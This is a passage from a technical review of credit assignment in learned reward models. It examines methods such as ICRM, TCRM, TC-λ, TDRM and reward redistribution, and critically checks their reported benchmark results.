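For language models, researchers usually apply smoothness to partial scores, which changes its effect on credit. A token's credit is the change it makes to the partial score, so penalising differences between neighbouring partial scores discourages giving any one token a lot of credit. If the score is fixed at 0 before the first token and at 3 after the last, three tokens get partial scores of (1, 2, 3) and equal credit. If the starting score isn't fixed, the penalty is zero at (3, 3, 3), which gives the first token all the credit.

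A real model is probably somewhere between these cases. Responses to the same prompt often open with the same words, and the model can score them differently only from the point where their words differ.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) develop this approach furthest in *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling*, with a method they call ICRM. They want a more accurate final score on responses the reward model hasn't seen, and don't use the partial scores to train a language model token by token. They hope that having to judge partial responses will make the reward model rely less on superficial features such as length.

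### When neighbouring partial scores should agree

Zhou and colleagues argue that two neighbouring partial scores should be similar if the next token was predictable. They take the reward of a partial response to be the probability that a response which begins this way will earn the top score. Let r_before be this probability before a token and r_after the probability once the token is in place. If the language model writes this token with probability p, then

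r_before = p × r_after + (1 − p) × r_other,

where r_other is the average reward over all the other tokens it might have written. Rearranging gives

r_before − r_after = (1 − p)(r_other − r_after).

Both rewards on the right lie between 0 and 1, so the two neighbours can differ by at most 1 − p. A token with probability 0.95 can change the reward by at most 0.05, while one with probability 0.1 can change it by as much as 0.9.

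In the earlier example about Australia's capital, the word "Sydney" lowered the predicted score from 0.6 to 0.1. If those predictions were exact probabilities of success, the model must have given "Sydney" a probability of at most 0.5, because a more likely mistake would have made the earlier prediction lower than 0.6.

The argument requires the probability p to come from the model that writes the responses. Preference datasets mix responses from many models, some of them unavailable, so Zhou and colleagues first fine-tune a language model to imitate the responses in the data and use its probabilities instead. They also apply the rule only to partial responses that differ by one token, because they assume one more token seldom changes the meaning much. This is usually true, though a word like "not" can reverse a sentence.

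### The ICRM loss

Zhou and colleagues turn each raw partial score into a number between 0 and 1 by subtracting the average partial score of the other response in the pair, then applying the logistic function σ. Without the subtraction, many scores would end up close to 0 or 1. Raw scores of 6 and 8, for instance, would become 0.998 and 0.9997. If the other response's average is 6, they instead become σ(0) = 0.5 and σ(2) = 0.88, which are easier to tell apart. Training treats the average as a constant.

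Let aₖ be the calibrated score after token k of the preferred response, and pₖ the probability of that token. The response adds

−Σₖ pₖ [aₖ log aₖ₋₁ + aₖ₋₁ log aₖ]

to the loss, with the sum starting at the second token. Training treats the factors in front of the logarithms as fixed weights. Each partial score thus gets more weight when its neighbour is already confident that the response is the preferred one, and when the token between them was predictable. For the rejected response, 1 − a replaces a throughout. The whole loss is 0.9 times the plain preference loss plus 0.1 times this term.

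Suppose two neighbouring scores in a preferred response are 0.6 and 0.8, and the token between them has probability 0.9. The derivative of −log σ(z) is −(1 − σ(z)), so this pair pushes the first raw score up by 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.288 and the second by 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.108. The lower score rises faster, so the gap narrows. In general, the difference between the two pushes is pₖ(aₖ − aₖ₋₁), the token's probability times the gap. If the probability were 0.1, both pushes would be one ninth as large.

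The loss therefore includes a smoothing force of the strength expected from the probability argument. But it also pushes both scores up, even when they are equal. Every part of a response gets the label of the whole response, "preferred" or "rejected". If a person prefers a response that opens with a mistake and then corrects it, this term raises the score of the mistake as well.

Zhou and colleagues considered penalising only the absolute difference between neighbouring scores. They added the shared labels because partial scores start out more or less random, and making random numbers agree has little value. The preference loss does make the last score meaningful, though, so in principle the penalty could make earlier scores meaningful too, working backwards through the response.

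### Results for ICRM

Zhou and colleagues tested mainly on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher in ordinary chat, hard chat questions, safety and reasoning. The baseline was GRM, a reward model with a different regulariser, which makes it keep its ability to generate text while it learns to score. They trained both ICRM and GRM from Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, on 40,000 comparisons. They also tested the plain penalty on absolute differences and versions of ICRM with one part removed.

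| Training method | RewardBench average (%) |
|---|---|
| GRM, as Zhou and colleagues reproduced it | 73.0 |
| Penalty on absolute differences | 73.3 |
| ICRM without weights from neighbouring scores | 73.5 |
| ICRM without next-token probabilities | 75.2 |
| ICRM | 75.8 |

The full ICRM method beat the baseline by 2.8 points. Removing the weights from neighbouring scores lowered the average by 2.3 points, so most of the gain depended on them. Removing the next-token probabilities, the part the theory is about, lowered it by only 0.6 points. The plain smoothness penalty beat the baseline by just 0.3 points, so smoothness alone explains little of ICRM's improvement.

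Zhou and colleagues give no error bars, so all of these differences are hard to interpret. The original GRM paper reported 69.5% with the same amount of data, 3.5 points below their reproduction. Differences in training settings may explain this gap, which is larger than the gain from the new loss. The gain was also uneven. Accuracy on hard chat questions rose from 41.0% to 48.2%, still worse than guessing, while accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 96.6% to 95.0%.

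The regulariser raised the average from 64.1% to 64.3% with 10,000 comparisons, and from 73.2% to 75.7% with 400,000. Its advantage was larger with more labels, which suggests that it doesn't mainly make up for a lack of them. On a larger model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and a different mix of data, it improved the final score by only half a point, from 86.3% to 86.8%.

The larger model's partial scores did improve more clearly. Zhou and colleagues replaced the final score with a weighted sum of the last few partial scores, in which each earlier token counted half as much as the next. ICRM reached 89.1% and GRM 86.8%. When each earlier token counted 0.9 times as much as the next, so that more of the response affected the score, GRM fell to 76.0% but ICRM stayed at 86.9%. Averaging is bound to do less harm when neighbouring partial scores agree, but agreement alone can't explain why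 ICRM did better with the weighted sum than with its own final score.

Better rankings can be useful even without further training. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 500 mathematics problems with N equal to 2, 4, 8 and 16. The reward models in these tests learned from single answers labelled right or wrong, not from comparisons. Averaged over the four values of N, the share of correct picks rose from 46.7% to 48.6% for answers by Llama 3, and from 12.6% to 13.3% for answers by Mistral, a gain of three or four problems. With 16 answers, ICRM picked correctly 50.0% of the time for Llama 3 and GRM 45.0%, but GRM was slightly ahead for Mistral.

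The gain almost disappeared when Zhou and colleagues used the reward models to train a language model. For every prompt, each reward model picked the best and worst of eight responses, and the language model learned from these pairs through DPO. A separate reward model then judged the results. The average score was 0.678 with ICRM and 0.676 with GRM. In direct comparisons, the ICRM policy won 50.6% of the time and lost 47.3%. With about 500 test prompts, this gap of 3.3 percentage points is smaller than its standard error of roughly 4.4 points.

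The ICRM policy wrote shorter responses, which fits the aim of relying less on length. However, this procedure used only the scores of complete responses, so it did not test whether smoother partial scores would help an algorithm such as PPO assign credit to tokens. Nikulkov uses smoothness differently and trains earlier scores to predict the later score, which is held fixed as the target.

ICRM requires few resources compared with collecting labels for every step. On the 2-billion-parameter model, it increased the time for one training iteration from 4.6 to 5.4 seconds, and the model that supplies the probabilities also had to be fine-tuned. Sharing most of that model's network with the reward model avoids some of this extra computation, but it reduced accuracy with 40,000 comparisons from 75.8% to 74.7%.

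### Abrupt events

Smoothness suits qualities that change gradually, such as a vehicle's distance from the nearest obstacle. But many important events are abrupt, such as a cup falling or one wrong digit ruining a calculation. Suppose the right reward is −10 at the moment of a collision and 0 at all other steps. The reward changes by 10 twice, so the squared penalty is 2 × 10² = 200. Spreading the −10 over five steps, at −2 each, reduces this penalty to 8. A penalty on absolute differences would fall from 20 to 4.

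The return is −10 in both cases, so a comparison that includes all five steps cannot correct the smoothing. Part of the penalty now falls on steps when the vehicle could still have braked, so an agent might learn to avoid narrow gaps that it could pass safely. Comparisons that include near misses would help, because the person judging them sees the approach without the crash.

Blurring an event can also be useful, because it gives the agent some warning. *DreamSmooth* (2023) spreads known rewards over neighbouring steps without changing their sum. The method is for agents that learn to predict their environment, including its rewards, and use the predictions to plan. These agents often struggle to predict the exact step of a rare reward, and smoothing makes an error of a few steps matter less. Smoothing preserves the best policy only in some cases.

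*SLOPE* (2026) tried this kind of smoothing on robot manipulation, using a bell curve with a standard deviation of eight steps, and found no significant gain over the original sparse reward. *SLOPE* proposes a competing method, so it may not have used the best settings for the smoothing. Both methods start with a reward whose timing is known, whereas a model trained on comparisons has to learn which event mattered.

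None of the three control studies tested the objection directly, but their tasks offer some clues. Brown and colleagues included Cliff Walking, where an agent loses 1 point per step, loses 100 if it walks off a cliff, and gains 5 per step once it reaches the goal. After learning from comparisons alone, the agent scored −252 on average over 250 steps. This suggests that it never reached the goal but hardly ever fell, so it had learned to avoid an abrupt event, the fall, despite the smoothness penalty. With good demonstrations added, the average rose to 670, but this excludes two of the 16 runs, in which the agent kept walking off the cliff.

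The hand-written task reward in Nayak and colleagues' work already included a large, unsmoothed penalty for crashes, so the vehicle did not depend on the learned reward to avoid them. The learned reward only had to add people's preferences for clearance and smooth driving, which are mostly gradual. That may be the best setting for a smoothness penalty, and good results there may not carry over to tasks where the model also has to learn abrupt events.

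In capture the flag, the boats can observe how many captures each team has made, so a reward that depends on the state can step up after a capture and stay high. The penalty for this is smaller than for a spike, which also has to fall again. Crowley and colleagues used absolute differences, so their first-difference term penalises a sharp step no more than a gradual rise of the same size. Their learned reward follows captures by both teams.

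ICRM handles abrupt changes by smoothing less where a token is surprising. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with two nearly identical answers on how to deal with people who disagree with you, one recommending respect and kind words and the other ignoring their view and using cruel words. The second answer's score fell only slightly at "ignore" and more sharply at "cruel", which Zhou and colleagues see as sensitivity to context. A critic could object that "ignore" had already made the advice bad and that the score was slow to reflect this.

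This approach has more trouble with predictable mistakes. If a language model almost always names Sydney as Australia's capital, its chance of a correct answer is already low before it writes "Sydney", and writing the word barely changes that chance. A small change in score then accurately reflects the chance of a correct answer, but it won't help a developer find the mistake.

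## The view that every partial score should predict the final score

A smoothness penalty keeps neighbouring partial scores close together, but it doesn't determine what those scores should be. Nikulkov proposes that the score after any token should equal the average final score of all responses that begin with the same tokens. If half of those responses score 4 and half score 0, their shared opening should score 2. A reward model with this property is also a value function, because it predicts the final score of an unfinished response. The credit for a token is then how much it changes that prediction.

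Nikulkov's method, Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM), adds two terms to the plain preference loss and needs no new labels or extra layers. The language models behind reward models already compute each output only from the tokens up to that point, so one network can predict the final score from a partial response and score a complete one.

### The two added terms

Let uₖ be the partial score after token k in a response of K tokens, so that u_K is the final score. The lookahead term compares every earlier score with the final one, and the smoothness term compares it with the next one:

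lookahead = Σₖ (uₖ − sg(u_K))²

smoothness = Σₖ (uₖ − sg(uₖ₊₁))²

Both sums end at the second-to-last token. The notation sg ("stopped gradient") means that training treats the quantity in brackets as a fixed number. Each term therefore moves the earlier score towards the later one, not the reverse. The full loss is the plain preference loss plus, for both responses in the pair, 0.01 times the lookahead term and 0.1 times the smoothness term.

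The squared error is what turns the lookahead target into an average. Suppose three responses share an opening and finish with scores of 3, 3 and 0. The model has to give the opening a single score u, and for any choice of u,

average of (u_K − u)² = variance of u_K + (average of u_K − u)².

Only the last part depends on u, and it is zero when u is the average, 2. Statisticians call this average the conditional expectation of the final score given the opening. With absolute errors, the best choice would be the median, 3, which doesn't reflect the risk of a bad ending.

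The smoothness term leads to the same value one token at a time. By the same argument, the best score just before the last token is the average of the possible final scores. The best score one token earlier is the average of those averages, weighted by how often each continuation occurs, which is again the average final score. Repeating this back to the first token gives every partial response its expected final score, given the tokens so far.

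These averages depend on which models finish the response, and in training those are the models that wrote the responses in the preference data. A weak opening gets a high score if those models usually finished it well, and Nikulkov accepts that a partial score measures the expected outcome rather than the quality of the text so far. The final score is also the reward model's own output, used in place of a true reward that nobody observes. If the model wrongly gives long answers higher scores, its partial scores will be trained to predict that error.

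### Why the gradient has to stop

Without the stopped gradient, the smoothness term would be the ordinary penalty on squared differences. If a three-token response has only one possible continuation, and its score is fixed at 0 before the first token and 3 after the last, minimising all the squared differences jointly gives the even ramp 0, 1, 2, 3. With the gradient stopped, the score after the second token moves to 3, and the score after the first token follows it. The starting score would too if it were not fixed. Every prefix would then get the final score, which is the right prediction when only one ending is possible.

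The difference matters more when a response can end in two ways. Suppose an opening has two equally likely continuations, one with a final score of 1 and the other with a final score of 0. The next token determines which continuation occurs, and one more token follows it.

| Training | Branch | Score of the opening | After the deciding token | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient stopped | good | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
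| Gradient stopped | bad | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint minimisation | good | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Joint minimisation | bad | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

With the gradient stopped, the deciding token gets a credit of plus or minus 0.5 and the token after it gets none. Joint minimisation gives half of that credit to the last token, even though the outcome was already certain by then. Nikulkov derives the general rule that, under joint minimisation, the best score is halfway between the previous score and the expected next one. The score therefore depends partly on the past, but a prediction should depend only on what may still happen.

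The change in score at each token depends on how likely the branches are. If the good branch has a probability of 0.9, the opening scores 0.9, the good token raises the score by 0.1 and the bad token lowers it by 0.9. If the bad branch has a probability of 0.9 instead, the bad token lowers the score by only 0.1. A common mistake therefore hardly changes the prediction, a weakness TCRM shares with the method of Zhou and colleagues.

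### Two ways to learn a value function

Reinforcement learning has long used both kinds of target. Monte Carlo learning trains each prediction on the actual outcome. Temporal-difference learning, for which Sutton (1988) gave the first formal results, trains each prediction on the next one. When a language model receives a single reward at the end of its response, with no discounting, the return from every partial response is the final score. The lookahead term then has the form of a Monte Carlo loss, and the smoothness term has the form of a temporal-difference loss.

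Maystre, Barello and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency*, had combined the two kinds of target a year earlier. Their method, TC-λ, trains a classifier to predict the label of a text from its first few tokens. The basic condition is that today's probability of a label should equal the average of tomorrow's probabilities. For a text of T tokens with a label of 1 or 0, let pₜ be the predicted probability of label 1 after token t. The target for pₜ is

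zₜ = λ^(T−t) × label + (1 − λ)(pₜ₊₁ + λpₜ₊₂ + λ²pₜ₊₃ + … + λ^(T−t−1)p_T),

where training treats the later predictions as fixed. At λ = 1 the target is the label itself, and at λ = 0 it is the next prediction. For example, if a text of three tokens has the label 1 and the predictions after its second and third tokens are 0.4 and 0.9, then with λ = 0.5 the target after the first token is 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.45) = 0.675.

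The next prediction can be a better training target than the true label, because the label is noisy for an early token: it also reflects everything that happened afterwards. Maystre and colleagues illustrate the gain with a chain of layers that contain W states each. A path starts in the first layer, moves to a random state in each following layer and ends in 0 or 1 with equal probability. The direct method estimates the chance of ending in 1 from a given starting state using only the paths that began there, about one in W. Temporal consistency uses the predictions for the second layer, which are trained on all the paths. With enough data, its expected squared error is W times smaller than the direct method's.

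Text doesn't have this structure if each state is the exact text so far. Two responses that have diverged never return to the same state, so their paths form a tree. Every path through a state in a tree has also passed through all the states before it, so the two methods give the same estimate when the model stores a separate number for each state. Any advantage on text must therefore come from the network treating similar texts alike. Maystre and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't strictly apply to language models and offer it as intuition.

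The experiments suggest that networks get some of the benefit. Maystre and colleagues tested text classification on four datasets. On OHSUMED, a set of medical abstracts, TC-λ was right 33.7% of the time after four tokens and 81.8% after the whole text. Training every prediction on the label gave 30.5% and 81.1%. The ordinary method needed a model about ten times larger to match TC-λ on this dataset.

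They also trained a verifier, a model that predicts whether a solution to a school mathematics problem will reach the right answer. The labels recorded only whether the final answer was correct. After eight tokens, the verifier ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one almost 70% of the time. Such early predictions save computation in best-of-N sampling. The procedure starts 2N solutions, keeps the N that the verifier scores highest after ten tokens, finishes those and picks one. It reached the same accuracy with 23% to 33% fewer tokens than finishing every solution. The verifier had only half a billion parameters, and none of the models they trained had more than 1.3 billion.

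### Accuracy halfway through a response

Nikulkov used about 80,000 comparisons of language model responses, training TCRM on nine tenths of them and holding out the rest for testing. He started from six sizes of Qwen3 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. He also trained ordinary reward models, ImplicitPRM and a version of TC-λ on the same data. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which each model scored the preferred response higher.

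| Starting model | Last token, plain loss | Last token, TCRM | Halfway, plain loss | Halfway, TC-λ | Halfway, ImplicitPRM | Halfway, TCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9 | 84.2 | 48.0 | 52.6 | 73.6 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5 | 86.5 | 52.3 | 54.9 | 75.3 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3 | 89.7 | 50.4 | 64.5 | 78.0 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3 | 90.4 | 52.0 | 62.0 | 77.8 | 74.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 | 92.5 | 51.1 | 71.7 | 79.8 | 84.7 |
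| Qwen3 14B | 93.2 | 93.6 | 60.1 | 86.3 | 79.7 | 88.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5 | 93.6 | 60.1 | not tested | 78.3 | 88.9 |

TCRM improved accuracy halfway through the response for every model and left accuracy at the last token almost unchanged. The paper's abstract reports an improvement from 50% to 88.9%, but the 88.9% is for Qwen3 32B, whose ordinary reward model already reached 60.1%, so the gain for that model is 28.8 points, not 39.

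TCRM's performance depends heavily on the starting model. At the halfway mark, ImplicitPRM was 10 and 18 points ahead of TCRM on the two smallest models and slightly ahead on Qwen3 8B. TCRM improved from 74.3% to 88.7% between the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. Nikulkov also halved the batch size for the larger model, which gave it about twice as many updates, so size may not fully explain the improvement.

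TCRM beat TC-λ in all six comparisons. One likely reason is that Nikulkov fixed λ at 0.95. The weight on the final outcome shrinks by 5% with each token back from the end, so 200 tokens back it is about 0.00004. Information about the outcome has to pass back through a long chain of predictions, whereas TCRM's lookahead term connects each partial score directly to the final one. A higher λ might have narrowed the gap.

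The result also holds to some extent on other data. When TCRM was trained on the original comparisons and tested on UltraFeedback, another preference dataset, it chose correctly 71.1% of the time at the halfway mark and 75.4% at the end. On a third dataset, about helpfulness and harmlessness, the same model was correct only 58.0% and 62.6% of the time. The partial scores thus generalise about as well as the final score, and both are poor on the third dataset.

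On RewardBench 2, a newer test of final scores, TCRM did best on Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 8B, although it beat the ordinary reward model by only about one point on the last two. On Qwen3 14B it scored 71.1, below the ordinary reward model's 72.2. On the two smallest models it beat the ordinary reward model but lost to both ImplicitPRM and TC-λ. These results are less uniform than Nikulkov's claim that TCRM consistently beats all the alternatives at larger sizes.

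### How strong the terms should be

The gradients of the two terms don't act on the final score directly, but the partial and final scores come from the same weights, so regularising the partial scores too strongly can degrade the final score. Nikulkov measured this on Llama 3.1 8B by using one term at a time.

| Term and weight | Last token (%) | Halfway (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 92.6 | 53.4 |
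| Lookahead, 0.01 | 92.7 | 77.9 |
| Lookahead, 0.03 | 92.0 | 80.3 |
| Lookahead, 0.1 | 88.3 | 66.8 |
| Lookahead, 1 | 72.8 | 68.4 |
| Smoothness, 0.1 | 92.4 | 61.1 |
| Smoothness, 1 | 91.9 | 75.5 |
| Smoothness, 3 | 91.5 | 82.1 |
| Smoothness, 10 | 87.3 | 76.7 |

A lookahead weight of 1 cut accuracy at the last token from 92.6% to 72.8%. Halfway accuracy was also worse than with a weight of 0.01, because predicting the final score is of little use when that score is bad. The lookahead term is useful only over a narrow range of weights, and problems start between 0.03 and 0.1.

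Smoothness with a stopped gradient does surprisingly well on its own, reaching 82.1% at the halfway mark while lowering final accuracy by about one point. The plain penalty on absolute differences that Zhou and colleagues tried barely improved their benchmark average, but they measured final scores, which TCRM hardly improves either. Combining the two terms at weights of 0.01 and 0.1 works better still, reaching 84.7% at the halfway mark, compared with 77.9% and 61.1% alone. Final accuracy stays at 92.5%.

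Nikulkov stops the gradient at the lookahead target because, he writes, final accuracy falls faster when the gradient passes through it. His published figures mostly show the opposite. With a weight of 1, final accuracy is 72.8% when the gradient is stopped and 83.8% when it isn't, and the stopped version is also less accurate at five of the six other weights he tried. The labels on the two sets of results may have been swapped, in which case the fall to 72.8% belongs to the version he rejected. If they weren't, the results contradict his reason for stopping the gradient.

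### What the partial scores respond to

In one of Nikulkov's examples, a user asks for the first ten Fibonacci numbers and the answer contains a 10 where there should be an 8. The ordinary model's partial scores fluctuate throughout. The TCRM score falls sharply at the wrong number, then partly recovers over the later numbers, which are correct. In an answer with eleven numbers, the TCRM score falls when the list continues past the tenth.

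Other examples show that a partial score can fall because the expected final score has fallen, even when the answer contains no error. If a user asks for the capital of Italy, an answer that begins "It is" loses some score because the reward model scores direct answers higher, and "Rome" then brings the score back up. Adding a true remark about the city also lowers the score at first, and the score partly recovers once the remark turns out to be true.

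Nikulkov also tested whether the partial scores are conditional expectations. He found that they start too low for responses people preferred and too high for those they rejected, and that both errors shrink towards the end. Even a perfect predictor would show this pattern, because sorting responses by their outcome uses information the predictor did not have, so the pattern alone does not show that the partial scores are poor predictions.

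In a second test, whose result is harder to explain away, the remaining change in score is positively correlated with the current score, so high scores tend to rise further and low scores to fall further. If the scores were exact expectations, the two would be uncorrelated. The partial scores are too moderate, and the model leaves some of the evidence in the text unused. Nikulkov concludes that the partial scores are only approximate expectations.

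### Finding the first error in a solution

ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the earliest wrong step in a mathematical solution, or recognise that there is none. Its F1 score is high only if a model does well on both flawed and correct solutions. Process reward models usually learn to find errors from labels on every step. Nikulkov trained an 8-billion-parameter TCRM on the data ImplicitPRM had used, which records only whether the final answer is right. He marked a step as wrong if the score fell across it by more than a threshold, which he chose on one of the benchmark's four parts, as is standard.

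| Model | Training labels | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72B | every step | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | every step | 73.5 |
| TCRM, 8B | final answers | 44.9 |
| ImplicitPRM, 8B | final answers | 43.2 |
| RLHFlow PRM (Mistral data), 8B | every step | 28.4 |
| ABC, 8B | final answers | 24.7 |
| TCRM, 8B | general preferences | 23.7 |

TCRM scores highest among the models trained without step labels, but it leads ImplicitPRM by only 1.7 points. That lead comes mostly from olympiad problems, and on school mathematics ImplicitPRM is ahead by 72.1 to 68.9. The step-labelled model that scores 78.3 is nine times as large, but size explains little of the gap, since its 7-billion-parameter version reaches 73.5. Good step labels raise scores far more here than any of these regularisers, though poor ones may not, since another step-labelled model scores 28.4.

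ABC divides a trained model's score among the tokens according to the model's attention weights. Nikulkov applied it to the TCRM model itself, so the partial scores and the attention weights came from the same network. The partial scores located errors much better than the attention weights did. But this was only one network, and it was trained to have good partial scores, so ABC might do better on a different one.

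### Temporal differences between reasoning steps

*TDRM* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) combines step labels with temporal differences. It trains a process reward model to score each step of a mathematical solution, roughly a sentence or paragraph, using labels that mark every step as correct or incorrect. It uses neither human comparisons nor the Bradley–Terry loss, so its results are only indirect evidence about reward models learned from preferences.

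The step labels were generated automatically. RLHFlow, which published the dataset, credits the labelling to an earlier method called Math-Shepherd, which has a language model finish the solution several times from each step and checks the final answers. Each label is therefore already a rough prediction of success.

In the one-step version, TDRM's target for step t is

clamp(rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁)),

where V is the model's own score between 0 and 1 for the next step, and the clamp replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. The reward rₜ depends on the label and the length of the step. It lies between 1 and 2 for a correct step and between −10 and 0 for an incorrect one.

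With these ranges, the temporal difference changes the ordinary labels little. For a correct step, the sum is always at least 1, so the target is 1, the same as the ordinary label. For an incorrect step, the target is 0 unless the reward is above −1. The two- and three-step versions add the rewards of the following steps, so a serious mistake can reduce the target of a correct step just before it. For instance, if a correct step worth 1.5 comes just before an error worth −6, the correct step's target is 0 when γ is close to 1.

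Zhang and colleagues first used the reward models to pick among sampled answers to 500 mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of correct picks for reward models that started from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

| Training of the reward model | Best of 128 | Best of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Final-answer labels only | 52.0 | 54.8 |
| Ordinary step labels | 53.4 | 56.2 |
| TDRM, one step ahead | 54.2 | 58.4 |
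| TDRM, two steps ahead | 55.4 | 56.2 |
| TDRM, three steps ahead | 54.2 | 56.8 |

The 6.6% gain in the abstract is the relative increase from 54.8 to 58.4, so it compares TDRM with a model that had no step labels. The gain over ordinary step labels is 2.2 points, or 11 problems. Both gains are for the one-step version, whose target differs least from the ordinary label. The two versions that look further ahead, and so use temporal differences more, gained 0 and 0.6 points over ordinary step labels with 1,024 answers.

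The gain is larger, up to 23.7%, in a tree search, which generates several possible next steps and continues from the one with the highest score. The baseline is again the model trained only on final answers. It is a weak baseline here because the search depends on scoring unfinished solutions, which that model never learned to do.

Zhang and colleagues also claim that TDRM needs far less training data for reinforcement learning, performing about as well with 2,500 problems as a rival approach does with 50,100. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, TDRM averaged 47.6 over five benchmarks and the rival averaged 46.6. Training on the same 2,500 problems with a simple check of the final answer, and no reward model, gave 44.9. On two smaller models, this check alone beat the rival with 50,100 problems. Most of the reduction in data therefore does not come from temporal differences, and the 2,500 figure also leaves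 out the data that trained the reward model.

Even the 2.7 points that TDRM added to the check's average on Qwen2.5-Math-7B are fragile, because they all come from four problems on one of the five benchmarks. TDRM solved 11 of the 30 problems on AIME24 instead of 7, and the changes on the other four benchmarks nearly cancel out.

This experiment did not spread reward across a solution either. The algorithm used the same total for every token in a solution, which was 0.2 times the reward model's score at a single late step plus 0.8 times the result of the answer check. When the reward model supplied the whole reward, without the answer check, the average fell to 27.5, below the untrained model's 31.5.

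### A reward model as PPO's critic

If TCRM is already a value function, PPO may not need to train a separate critic. Nikulkov tested this on Llama 3.1 8B in three ways. The first used TCRM as the critic's starting point. The second kept TCRM fixed and used it as both reward model and critic. The third also kept TCRM fixed, but trained only a small set of extra weights (a LoRA adapter) for the critic.

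| Setup | Peak memory per GPU | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 75.1 GB | 66.4 s |
| TCRM with a small adapter | 54.9 GB (−27%) | 67.7 s (+2%) |
| Fixed TCRM | 54.8 GB (−27%) | 54.1 s (−19%) |

An AI judge compared two language models' answers to 1,000 prompts. One model was trained in the ordinary way and the other with TCRM. The judge preferred the TCRM model's answer 33.7% of the time and the ordinary model's 34.3%. The rest were ties or verdicts that changed with the order of the answers. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.85), but with this many prompts, a true difference of about five percentage points in either direction is still possible.

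The TCRM model in this comparison used the adapter, which saved memory but no time. The evidence that the faster, fixed version preserves quality is that a separate reward model gave the fixed version's answers scores comparable to those from ordinary PPO. The language model's KL divergence from its starting point was also 26% lower with the fixed version.

TCRM was also accurate from the start of PPO training, while an ordinary critic took 20 to 30 training steps to become accurate. When Nikulkov froze the language model for the first 25 steps so that the ordinary critic could catch up, the language model ended up clearly worse because it had learned nothing from those steps.

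However, Nikulkov ran PPO with λ = 1, where an inaccurate critic does not bias the result. This makes it easier for a fixed critic to succeed even as the language model moves away from the critic's training data. It also means that changes in the partial score were never used as credit for individual tokens. Nikulkov leaves the use of dense token rewards in reinforcement learning to future work.

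## The view that reward should follow the importance of each step

A person who prefers one attempt to lift a cup over another may have chosen because of one or two moments, such as the fingers closing on the handle. Spreading the reward evenly would then give most of it to steps that didn't affect the choice. TCRM credits a step with the change in the expected score. Another method first estimates how important each step was, then steers the reward towards the important ones.

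The idea comes from work on delayed rewards, where the environment provides a trajectory's return only at the end. The return is then known and only has to be divided among the steps. A reward model trained on comparisons has to learn the return as well, so any error in the return carries over into the reward for each step.

### Dividing a known return

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) trained a network to predict a trajectory's final return after every step, and rewarded each step with the change in that prediction. If the predicted return rises from 1 to 3 when the gripper closes, that step gets a reward of 2. TCRM's increments follow the same rule, but RUDDER applies it to a return from the environment. Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that dividing the return differently leaves the best policy unchanged, as long as every trajectory keeps its total and there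 is no discounting. In the ideal division, the expected future reward is always zero, so the agent can judge an action by its immediate reward alone.

Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, divide each return evenly across the steps of its trajectory, which they call "non-committal", instead of trying to find the important steps. They then average the result over all the past trajectories that contain the same state and action. The averaged rewards can still differ between steps. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, and the arm gripped the cup in trajectories with returns of 1, 1 and 0.4 but waved about in trajectories with returns of 1, 0 and 0.2. Gripping then gets a reward of 0.8 and waving gets 0.4, up to a constant factor.

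A robot with continuous movements almost never repeats a state and action exactly, so each stored step is given the return of its own trajectory, and the value network does the averaging. Gangwani and colleagues tested this on simulated locomotion tasks that gave the whole return at the last step, with five runs per task. The standard algorithm learned nothing useful from the delayed return. With even credit it learned well, and faster than two methods that train an extra network to produce dense rewards. Any method for finding the important steps therefore has to outperform even credit.

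Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, found a middle course between even credit and learned credit. They fit a reward function whose sum over a trajectory should match the known return G. Summing over a thousand steps is expensive, so they pick K of the T steps at random, add up their rewards and multiply by T/K. The squared error of this estimate, averaged over the random choices, is

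(G − Σₜ rₜ)² + T² × Var(r) × (1/K) × (1 − (K − 1)/(T − 1)),

where Var(r) is the variance of the rewards within the trajectory. The first part is the ordinary error. The second is a penalty on uneven rewards, which appears only because of the sampling.

For the cup with a return of 3, the early reward (3, 0, 0) has a variance of 2. Its penalty is 9 × 2 = 18 with K = 1, 4.5 with K = 2, and 0 with K = 3. The even reward (1, 1, 1) has no penalty for any K. The late reward (0, 0, 3) has the same penalty as the early one because variance ignores the order of the steps. This makes the penalty different from a smoothness penalty, although Ren and colleagues describe the rewards it favours as smooth.

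Ren and colleagues tested the method on locomotion tasks of up to 1,000 steps, with K = 64 and 30 runs per task. When they subtracted the variance penalty from the loss, agents learned more slowly and ended up with worse policies in most tasks. But K = 1, which spreads credit evenly, was generally worse than larger values. A moderate pull towards even credit therefore generally did better than either no pull or the strongest one. They suggest that the method could be extended to reward models learned from preferences.

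### How Hindsight PRIOR works

Verma and Metcalf brought reward redistribution to preference learning with Hindsight PRIOR. It divides reward among a segment's steps by importance rather than evenly, and estimates that importance once the whole segment is available. Training has five steps.

1. A transformer learns to predict the next state from the states and actions so far. Researchers call such a network a world model. It trains on experience the agent has already stored, so it needs no labels and no extra attempts.
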